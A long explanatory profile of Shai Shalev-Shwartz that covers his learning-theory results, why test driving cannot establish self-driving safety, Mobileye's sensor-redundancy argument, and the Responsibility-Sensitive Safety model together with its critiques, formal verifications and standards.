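# Shai Shalev-Shwartz on provable safety for self-driving cars and on extreme AI risk

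## His work in learning theory, and why test driving cannot prove a car safe

Shai Shalev-Shwartz is an Israeli computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of machine learning and the safety of self-driving cars. He is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the chief technology officer of Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers. Mobileye says in its profile of him that its technology is in about 230 million vehicles. He previously held research posts at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Google and IBM. He has done most of his safety work with Amnon Shashua, a professor at the same university who co-founded Mobileye in 1999 and became its chief executive when Intel bought it in 2017. They also founded Mentee Robotics, with Lior Wolf, in 2021, and the AI company doubleAI. Mobileye dates doubleAI's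 founding to 2024, while Globes dates it to August 2023 in *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI*. Globes reported in *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026) that Shashua told Mobileye's board in July 2026 that he would step down once it had found a successor. The article mentions no change in Shalev-Shwartz's post.

### Learning theory

The field he comes from goes back to Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 defined learning from random examples. The learner receives examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each with its correct label, and must return a rule for labelling new ones. With probability at least 1−ν, the rule should be wrong on at most a fraction δ of future examples. The guarantee is only probabilistic because an unlucky sample can mislead any method. A class of rules is learnable if some finite number of examples, depending on δ and ν but not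 on the distribution, is enough. This is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, where ν governs the "probably" and δ the "approximately". If the class holds N rules and one of them is perfect, about ln(N/ν)/δ examples suffice, and the learner can return any rule that fits them all.

Shalev-Shwartz wrote his doctoral thesis on online learning under Yoram Singer. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, possibly from an adversary, and the learner is judged against the best fixed rule in hindsight. His monograph *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* treats many such algorithms as one procedure for minimising a sequence of convex losses. With Shai Ben-David he wrote the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), which develops the subject from the definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

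Most of his other theoretical results show where textbook intuitions fail. With Ohad Shamir, Nathan Srebro and Karthik Sridharan, he showed that some problems are learnable even though training error is a poor guide to true error for some rules in the class. In that general setting, a problem is learnable exactly when it has a good learner whose output barely depends on any single example, a property called stability. With Amit Daniely, Sivan Sabato and Ben-David, he found that when there are many possible labels, two learners that both fit the sample perfectly can need very different amounts of data. With Daniely and Nati Linial, he developed a way to show that certain problems are computationally hard even for "improper" learners, which may return a rule from outside the class they are measured against. He supervised Daniely's doctorate jointly with Linial, and Alon Gonen and Eran Malach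 were also his doctoral students.

### Failures of gradient descent

PAC learning theory addresses how many examples are needed to learn a good rule, but not whether a practical algorithm can find it. For neural networks, the practical algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) presents four kinds of simple problem on which gradient descent gets stuck or improves very slowly.

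The cleanest example is parity. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and its label depends on a hidden subset of the positions. The label is +1 if the number of ones in those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. Training has to find the right subset among 2^d possible ones.

The network's output on input x is p(x), the derivative of that output with respect to the weights is g(x), and the correct label is h(x). With squared loss, the gradient is the average over x of (p(x) − h(x))·g(x). The target h enters only through the average of h(x)·g(x), which measures how well each component of g correlates with the label. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and the 2^d parities behave like perpendicular axes in a space of functions. The squared correlations of a component of g with all the parities therefore add up to at most its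 squared length, so it can correlate strongly with only a few of them. Averaged over the possible targets, its squared correlation with the label is at most its squared length divided by 2^d. Summing over the components proves the theorem that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/2^d, where G² bounds the mean squared size of g.

At d = 30 there are about a billion possible targets, and the part of the gradient that depends on the right one has a typical size of at most G/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from batches of random examples, and the noise in those estimates hides such a small difference. Averaging out the noise would take on the order of 2^d examples. This matches the experiment, in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity function. Its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell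 as d grew, and around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing.

A deeper or wider network does not help, since the theorem holds for any architecture. The data contain enough information, because Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, recovers the hidden subset from little more than d examples. Learning fails because the method uses the examples only through gradients. The result also depends on the target being random. A suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, which is one fixed function.

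The second experiment bears on how to build a car. Each input was a set of k small images, 28 pixels square, each showing one straight line that sloped up or down. The label was again a parity, this time of the slopes. The network's design suited the task, with one part scoring each image and another combining the scores. End-to-end learning used only the final label as its training signal, while the decomposed version also gave the first part the correct slope of every image. The decomposed version reached a good solution within 2,500 training steps for every k that the team tried. End-to-end learning, given 20,000 steps, worked for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely from k = 3 onward.

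Each half of the problem is easy on its own, so the failure at three images is striking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced it to the same cause as before. In an idealised version of the task, the gradient's information about the slope detector shrinks exponentially as the number of images, k, grows. They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training and found it close to zero from k = 3 on. They concede that decomposing the problem requires someone to supply the intermediate labels.

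It is uncertain how far this applies to real perception. Camera images of roads are not random parities, and a gradient method can make progress when learning part of the target already reduces the error. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, describes a family of distributions on which a gradient method, training one layer at a time, learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. The 2017 results therefore show that ample data and a large enough network do not guarantee that end-to-end learning for driving will succeed, but they do not rule it out.

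### Counting failure-free hours

Once training has finished successfully, the PAC calculation with a single rule in the class gives the amount of driving that would show the software is safe.

Say the car fails in any given hour with probability δ or more, and the hours are independent. The chance that it gets through m hours without a failure is at most (1−δ)^m. Since 1−δ ≤ e^(−δ), that is at most e^(−δm). Requiring this to be no larger than ν and solving for m gives

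m ≥ ln(1/ν)/δ.

After that many hours without a failure, an engineer can say with confidence 1−ν that the failure rate is below δ. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/ν) is about 3, so the test must last about three times as long as the average time between failures it is meant to establish. If a failure occurs during the test, it must run even longer.

This shows how many hours are enough. Showing that fewer are not enough requires an inequality in the other direction, and for small δ, 1−δ ≥ e^(−2δ). A car that fails once in 1/δ hours on average will therefore pass a test of 1/δ hours with probability at least e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, and when it does, its test results will be the same as those of a car that never fails.

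In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving, and estimated how much test driving it would take to show that a car is safe. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they held that society would accept self-driving cars only if the rate were a thousand times lower, or 10^(−9) per hour. Checking that rate would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, which is what 3.3 million American drivers cover in a year. Checking it with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as much driving.

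Researchers with no stake in Mobileye reached a similar view by a different calculation. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) used German road deaths to estimate how many camera frames people would have to label to test a perception system directly. Under their most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion frames, and labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

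The amount of test driving needed depends heavily on the thousandfold target, though. Showing only that a car is no deadlier than a human driver takes about 3 million hours, which 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in a month. Shashua defended the stricter figure in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, using injuries instead of deaths. He put the human record at one injury accident per 50,000 hours, assuming an average speed of 10 miles an hour. A fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would then have an accident every day if it were ten times safer than people, and one a quarter if it were a thousand times safer. His argument is about what a fleet operator could survive commercially, and he says a tenfold improvement would be a huge achievement for society. A later safety architecture by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three Mobileye colleagues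 sets a less strict minimum. According to aeemobility's summary in *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and must also take no unreasonable risks.

A second practical weakness of the count is that it must start again whenever the software changes, because the bound applies to one fixed system and a new version has its own unknown failure rate. Old recordings cannot establish that rate for a new driving policy, the part of the system that decides what the car does, because other road users respond to the car. If the new version had braked earlier, the driver behind would have reacted differently, and the recording does not show that reaction.

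Engineers can, however, test each new version of a sensing system on stored drives, because a camera records the same pedestrian whichever program later analyses the picture. By the PAC formula, checking a thousand versions on the same recordings takes only about three times as much data as checking one, since ln(N/ν) rises from about 3 to about 10. But the formula assumes that nobody used the earlier results to design the later versions, and engineers normally do use them.

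### Two channels in place of one

Even if developers can reuse recordings, they still have to record a billion hours. To reduce this number for sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed building several subsystems that use different sensors. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error with probability p per hour, and the errors are independent, the probability that two of them err in the same hour is p². Two subsystems that each fail once in 30,000 hours would therefore fail together once in 900 million hours. Each subsystem then has to be tested only against the 1/30,000 rate, which takes 90,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence.

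Their 2017 design combined three subsystems by majority vote because sensing can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, the system overlooks a real danger. In a ghost, it reports a danger that is not there, and the car may brake hard in front of traffic. Under a majority vote, either error occurs only if at least two subsystems make it at the same time. If p is the probability per hour that a subsystem makes a given kind of error, the total risk is at most 6cp², because there are three possible pairs and two kinds of error. The constant c allows for dependence between subsystems and equals 1 if they are independent. For a total risk of 10^(−9) per hour and c = 1, each subsystem may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. They therefore spoke of testing for on the order of 10^5 hours instead of 10^9.

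Mobileye went on to develop a version with two channels, under the trademark True Redundancy. One uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The industry usually merges data from all sensors into a single model of the surroundings, but each of Mobileye's channels builds its own complete model, which then passes through the RSS rules. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a separate test fleet for each channel. In the finished car, the cameras are the main system and the radar-lidar channel is the backup. Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

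On its *True Redundancy* page, Mobileye promises validation with tens of thousands of hours of data where a merged system would need hundreds of millions. The sampling bound reproduces both numbers. Testing Shashua's target of one failure in 50 million hours directly takes 150 million hours. The square root of 50 million is about 7,000, and testing a channel to one failure in 7,000 hours takes about 21,000 hours. Each channel alone could cause accidents seven times as often as a human driver, and the pair would still be a thousand times safer than a human driver.

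With only two channels, however, multiplying the error rates works for only one kind of error. If either channel can make the car brake, the rates of missed objects multiply, but the rates of false detections add up. The car also needs code to arbitrate between the channels, and the analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Ars Technica in 2018 that such code brings failures of its own. According to the same article, *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*, the approach suits Mobileye's business. Waymo runs its own taxis, so it can add one city at a time and accumulate miles as it goes, while a supplier to carmakers has to deliver something that works everywhere on the day of sale.

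### Are the errors independent?

The whole reduction in testing depends on this assumption. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua gave physical reasons for it. Bad weather obscures a camera's view but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects interfere with radar but not with cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that aren't there. They added that in really bad conditions the impaired sensors would make the car drive slowly, so a mistake would matter less. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised them for stating their assumptions openly but doubted this one, and said somebody would have to demonstrate it in practice.

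Even a weak correlation between two subsystems' failures makes it much more likely that both fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this happens with a probability of about ρp + p², where p is each subsystem's probability of failure per hour and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 for none, 1 if they always fail together). With p = 1/30,000 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 300 times the second, and the pair fails once in 3 million hours instead of once in 900 million. In the 2017 notation, c rises from 1 to about 300. Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives roughly the right answer only if ρ is about as small as p.

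They also measured failure correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Changing the architecture had almost no effect on the correlation, and using separate training data lowered it somewhat. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. These figures do not transfer to Mobileye's cars, because the networks erred often on these toy problems and a radar differs from a camera far more than one viewing angle does from another. Still, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes a correlation near zero, and Mobileye's accounts of True Redundancy do not report a measured correlation.

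Independence is hard to measure. Suppose the cameras fail once in 30,000 hours. To confirm independence, engineers would have to show that the radar-lidar channel also fails in no more than about one in 30,000 of the hours when the cameras fail. Under the sampling bound, that requires 90,000 camera failures, which would take 2.7 billion hours of driving to collect. Gottschalk and colleagues use confidence intervals and reach the same result, that proving the correlation is low enough takes as much data as the direct test that redundancy was supposed to replace.

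That leaves engineering judgement, backed by tests that provoke failures instead of waiting for them. Such tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to provoke, and the difficult ones may not look like sensor failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that redundancy works reasonably well against isolated problems such as sun glare on a camera. It works less well against software faults that delay or freeze the data before the car combines it, and against calibration faults, which shift measured positions while every sensor still appears to work. Two separately built channels give some protection against these faults, but none against a fault in a component they share.

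## A formal model of safe driving: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

### Taking safety out of the reward

Because accidents are rare, a driving policy is hard to train as well as to test. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward for the results, and adjusts itself to raise its average reward. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua asked how large a penalty for accidents would make such a system drive safely.

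Their example is a car learning to overtake. The reward for a drive without an accident is between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went, and the reward for a drive with an accident is −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can get a higher average reward than a careful one, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the reward is then about pr², which is larger than 1/p. For p = 10^(−9), the variance exceeds a billion, and the learner would need more than a billion drives to estimate its average reward to within 1. It would also need about a billion drives to have its first accident. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the usual way to reduce variance, fails because the learner has to estimate the baseline from the same noisy rewards.

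Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore moved safety out of the reward and split the policy into two parts. A neural network learns what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label of "give way", "take way" or "keep an offset" for each nearby car. A non-learned planner then looks for the path that best fits the Desires, subject to hard constraints. The path may not leave the road or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time. Bad training can still produce foolish Desires, but the planner will not carry them out if they break a constraint.

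They tried this in simulation on a double merge, where traffic arrives from two sides and many cars want to cross to the other side. The network first imitated human drivers, and then two groups of simulated cars took turns learning against each other for ten rounds. The team called this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data. They reported no accident rates. *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction* (2016), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and two colleagues, approached the same problem differently, by training a network to predict the near future and then optimising the driving policy through that predictor.

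The hard constraints of 2016 still depended on predicting where other cars would go. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017, replaces those predictions with limits on what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do.

### Five rules and a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on all sides, can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the car park. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident. Their starting point is the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out case by case what is reasonable, while RSS puts one interpretation into formulas.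 It has five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front. A formula gives the distance to keep.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. A similar formula gives the sideways distance, assuming that both cars drift towards each other for a moment before they correct.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited. The driver must allow for hidden cars and pedestrians, moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit.
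5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. If someone else breaks the rules, a driver who can safely swerve or brake out of trouble must do so.

The first rule shows how the others work. Imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes too, though perhaps less hard. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which it still stops in time:

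d = max(0, vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)).

Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least bmin, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most bmax. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last, which is subtracted, is the front car's braking distance.

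The table shows the result for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 2 m/s².

| Response time ρ | Rear car's braking bmin | Front car's braking bmax | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 159 m |

The same theorem covers every row, so it doesn't determine which distance to keep. Its guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² when the formula allowed for 8, it stops about 6 metres sooner, and a follower that kept exactly the minimum distance and did only the minimum braking will hit it. Raising bmax makes it rarer for a car to brake harder than assumed, but lengthens the gap. In the last row, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the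 values, and allow different values for robots and people, and for wet, icy or snowy roads.

### Proper response, proof and blame

A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. The proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car has come up behind another, the rear car may do anything within its acceleration limit during the response time, and must then brake at bmin or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. If the cars were side by side and drifted together, both must stop moving towards each other.

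The proof that a car following these rules never hits the one in front is by induction over time. The car may not set off from rest in a dangerous situation, so it starts at a safe distance. The cars can't collide while the distance is safe, because they would have to come too close before they touched. When the distance first becomes unsafe, it was safe until that moment, so by definition the proper response will still prevent a crash, even if the front car brakes at bmax. The rear car makes that response until it is either at a safe distance or standing still, and then the same argument applies again.

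This structure greatly reduces the computation the car needs. Because following the rule at each moment is enough, the computer does not have to search possible futures for a harmless-looking move that leads to a crash much later. It can also consider every other vehicle separately, work out the limit each one places on the car's acceleration, and apply the strictest. A small change to the rules could remove these advantages. If drivers also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead.

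The result for rear-end crashes requires only the rear car to comply, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than bmax. The theorem for roads with several lanes is weaker, because it excludes collisions only if every driver complies, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". If only some drivers comply, others can still hit a compliant car, and RSS then only assigns blame. It holds a driver responsible for a crash if that driver failed to make the proper response. A compliant car is therefore never responsible, but this is true by definition and matters only if courts and the public would assign blame in the same way.

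Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a collision for which they accept that nobody is clearly responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with no room to swerve, hits that vehicle. The follower did nothing wrong under RSS, since it was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leading car broke the rules, but it was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could have resolved the case by making drivers assume that a stopped car may always be hidden ahead, but they judged that impossible on a normal motorway.

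Mobileye states the guarantee with fewer conditions. In *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023), the company says it believes any self-driving car that follows the five rules "will never cause an accident", and it invites outsiders to look for a scenario the rules cannot handle.

### Ice, sensors and timid driving

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), published two years after RSS appeared, describes one such scenario, though a narrow one. The distance formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, and its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would collide before stopping.

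For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s with ρ = 1 s and a = 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by 2.5 metres during its response time and by another 2.5 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 5 metres. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases. The RSS definition of a safe distance was already sound, since it requires that the cars never collide.

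Their broader objection is that nobody knows the true values of the parameters. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, on the slope, and on how much of that grip the car is already using to turn. Two cars a few seconds apart can meet different conditions, as when the leader brakes on a cleared strip of road and the follower is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance at 25 m/s for 42 combinations of braking ability. It was about 40 metres when both cars had good grip, but 727 metres for a car on ice behind one that could brake extremely hard. Drivers would not accept a 727-metre gap on a summer's day, and even that gap might be too short to prevent a collision. In one example from Koopman and colleagues, the leading car slides through an icy valley, partway up the far side and then backwards into its follower.

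They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill. Engineers would prove safety in each region by assuming the worst case for that region, and the car would switch between regions as conditions changed. The proof then holds whenever the car has chosen the right region, but that choice is correct only with some probability. If the car does not notice black ice, for example, it will keep a distance that was proven safe for a road with better grip. The proposal extends RSS more than it refutes it, which fits the study's origin. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research.

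RSS also assumes that the car knows what is around it. A distance rule can't protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed, and noisy speed measurements can make a dangerous gap look safe. Mobileye replies that perception and driving policy need separate treatment. Engineers can count perception errors because people agree on whether there was a car in front, and the company tries to make these errors rare with redundant sensor channels. People may disagree about whether the car should have yielded at a junction, so for driving decisions the company uses RSS and aims for zero failures. This division is sensible, but the proof covers only the decisions, so perception errors can still cause crashes however good the rules are.

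Other critics worry that worst-case rules make cars drive too cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues share the concern and list usefulness among the goals of RSS. In the 2017 paper, they reject one possible rule because it would require a 45-metre gap at 30 m/s, when drivers often keep much less. By that standard, only the third row of the table is acceptable. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At that speed, if cars are 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,000 an hour with gaps of 103 metres and about 1,660 with gaps of 60 metres.

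Mobileye answers that every society already accepts some risk in return for mobility. On a street lined with parked cars, a driver would have to crawl to allow for a child riding out suddenly on a fast electric bike, and nobody drives like that. The company wants regulators to define "reasonable risk" for driving policies much as they do when they set speed limits. Two countries could then choose different values, and cars in both would satisfy the same theorem but crash at different rates.

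### Vision Zero

*Vision Zero* (2018), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, gives a fuller answer on traffic flow. It is named after a Swedish policy of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries. Measures such as speed bumps slow everybody down, and a journey takes about two thirds longer at 30 km/h than at 50. *Vision Zero* proposes applying RSS to cars with human drivers and intervening only when a driver gets too close.

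Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, acts when a collision is at most about two seconds away at current speeds. If one car drives at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s, it does not act until they are about 2 centimetres apart. The proposed system, automatic preventive braking, would use the RSS distance, which allows for the front car braking suddenly. It would start early and brake gradually harder. Since a false alarm would cause only a mild slowdown, engineers could make the detector more sensitive and leave it on at motorway speeds.

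However, gentle braking requires a longer safe distance. With both cars at 30 m/s, bmin = 6 and bmax = 8, the paper's formula gives about 62 metres if the braking builds up by 2 m/s² every second, and about 100 metres if it builds up half as fast. Whether traffic keeps flowing therefore again depends on the chosen parameters, and *Vision Zero* reports no traffic simulation or road trial to test this.

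Its estimate that the system would prevent roughly 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes comes from assuming that the system fails in one dangerous situation out of a hundred, so it is not a measurement either. For comparison, the paper cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that one failure in a hundred would be far too many for a car with no driver to step in.

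### Machine-checked proofs and goals

The case Koopman and colleagues found shows how easily a proof can rest on an unnoticed restriction. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related criticism that RSS states its rules as equations of motion and not in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and separates the duty not to drive aggressively from the permission to drive assertively.

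*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel and is optimal in that direction. The proof does not cover sideways movement. The paper also translates the verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so that engineers can compare the model with simulated cars and trace any counterexample back to the model.

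A car can obey RSS and still fail to get where it needs to go, which is a different gap that Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues addressed. Their example is a car that must cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a given spot, perhaps because of a fault. As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes, the original rules are necessary for this manoeuvre but not sufficient, because they only prevent collisions. A car that always braked when in doubt might never reach the shoulder.

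Their extension, goal-aware RSS, uses a program logic described in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023). Each statement in the logic has four parts: a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a result that holds at the end, and a safety condition that holds throughout. Ordinary RSS needs only the safety condition, while goal-aware RSS also proves the result. For the pull-over case, the method splits the journey into lane changes and a final stop, and works backwards. The starting condition for stopping safely at the right spot becomes the goal of the last lane change, and so on back to the start of the journey. The manoeuvres can include accelerating as well as braking.

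The drawback is that somebody has to derive and prove a rule for each kind of scenario. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) does this for intersections. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped that a few general definitions would cover all roads. Those definitions may be enough for avoiding collisions, but reaching a goal takes more work.

### Standards and use

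The most prominent standard to come out of this debate is IEEE 2846, which the engineering body IEEE published in April 2022. Jack Weast of Intel, Koopman's co-author, chaired the working group for more than two years, and IEEE's June 2022 status report names Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a Mobileye competitor, as acting chair after him. The standard sets a minimum list of assumptions about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users that any safety model must take into account, but it does not prescribe RSS. According to the working group, it leaves out perception errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The industry has thus agreed on what a model like RSS must cover, but not on which model to use. Nvidia, for example, published its own model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019.

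The working group later produced IEEE 3321-2024, which gives guidance on finding suitable values for the assumptions. It also produced an amendment to the original standard, and IEEE approved the amendment in 2025. The group has no further projects under way.

RSS itself has been adopted more directly in China. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance for intelligent transport there approved a standard in 2019 that takes its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. Mobileye also cites a paper in which it applied RSS to the American road safety regulator's pre-crash scenarios, but the paper is not an endorsement by the regulator. Mobileye's list of standards includes no law that requires RSS. Intel released an open-source C++ library that implements RSS, so developers can try the model themselves.

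Mobileye still relies on RSS, which it names in *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) as one of two safety frameworks for its self-driving system. In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for cars that drive themselves within set conditions, and S&P Global reported that the audit confirmed conformity with a European Union regulation on automated driving. The recommendation covers how the company manages safety and does not certify the RSS model. In June 2026 Mobileye announced that it would also run its own robotaxi service, starting in an American city in 2027. As an operator, it will have a more direct financial interest in how regulators and courts define responsibility for a crash.

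## Why he distrusts end-to-end learning, and how he would make AI reasoning reliable

RSS can govern a car only if the system has a step between seeing the road and acting on it where rules can be applied. End-to-end driving has no such step, because a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have argued against building cars this way since 2016. Both have a commercial interest in the argument, since Mobileye sells systems built from separate modules and competes with Tesla, the main target of their criticism. They later raised a similar concern about language models, where one unchecked mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning.

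### Rare failures as coincidences

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) start from the sampling bound, under which ruling out rare failures takes a lot of data, and they expect training to take far more data than validation. To reduce the data needed, they treat a dangerous failure as several ordinary events that happen together. For example, the car overlooks a vehicle it is about to hit only if its detector misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position. Each event is common enough for engineers to measure from a modest amount of data, and they can then multiply the two frequencies to estimate how often the failure occurs.

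The multiplication is valid only if the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one anywhere else. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider this assumption reasonable because nearby vehicles are easier to detect, and because unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. Their general formula allows each event to be up to c times more likely when the others occur.

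Suppose a camera detector and a radar detector are each tested on a million random examples and miss nothing. With 95 per cent confidence, the formula puts each miss rate below 15 in a million. If c = 1, both miss the same vehicle less than once in 4.6 billion examples. The same test result for an end-to-end network would establish only that its failure rate is below 3 in a million.

This generalizes the argument for True Redundancy, and correlated errors weaken both in the same way. For example, an overturned lorry lying across the lane is both unusual and directly ahead. The bound also has a remainder, the probability that the car fails even though every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a burst tyre as an example and assume that such cases are rare enough. But the remainder also includes every hazard for which the engineers built no module. Measuring it takes as many examples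 as testing an end-to-end network, so splitting up the system saves data only on the failures that its designers thought of.

### The case against a single network

In 2023 Tesla indicated that it would replace its engineered driving software with one large network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, replied that this was neither necessary nor sufficient. They doubted that regulators, who could set the parameters of RSS, could dictate a network's exact behaviour in every situation. They also argued that engineers must be able to fix a repeatable mistake without making the car worse elsewhere, and cited evidence that GPT-4 had deteriorated as OpenAI tried to improve it. Even the best language models, they added, often made embarrassing mistakes, and developers were already connecting them to calculators and other ordinary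 code.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, restated the case in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises because a system's design cannot represent everything that matters. Variance is the error on new cases that comes from fitting the training data too closely. A compound AI system, built from several learned and hand-written parts, accepts some bias in return for lower variance. Mobileye's cars first build a "sensing state", a description of the surrounding road users, lanes and obstacles. The driving policy cannot use anything this description leaves out, but each part needs much less data. An end-to-end network avoids that bias but needs far more data to reduce its variance.

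They also conceded that the two designs can overlap. An engineered system can include a subsystem that skips the sensing state, and Mobileye already trains neural networks for many of its components. An end-to-end network can have a second output that reports the sensing state. It then learns to recognise a tractor on the verge even when the tractor doesn't affect the steering, so it is better prepared for one straight ahead. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla does this, because its cars display the surrounding traffic and it bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to produce training data. End-to-end learning also still requires hand-written code. Tesla had to filter its training data to exclude drivers who rolled through stop signs, and bugs in the code that selects data may be harder to find than bugs in the car's code.

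Their main argument concerns rare events. Suppose a system fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 different situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet about one of them a day. To make the system ten times safer, engineers must fix 900 of these situations, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say would take around three years. That estimate is too low even on their own assumptions, because new failures become rarer as engineers fix the old ones. Each situation turns up about once in 1,000 days, so finding 900 of them would take about 2,300 days, or more than six years. Even the longer estimate assumes that every repair works and causes no new failures.

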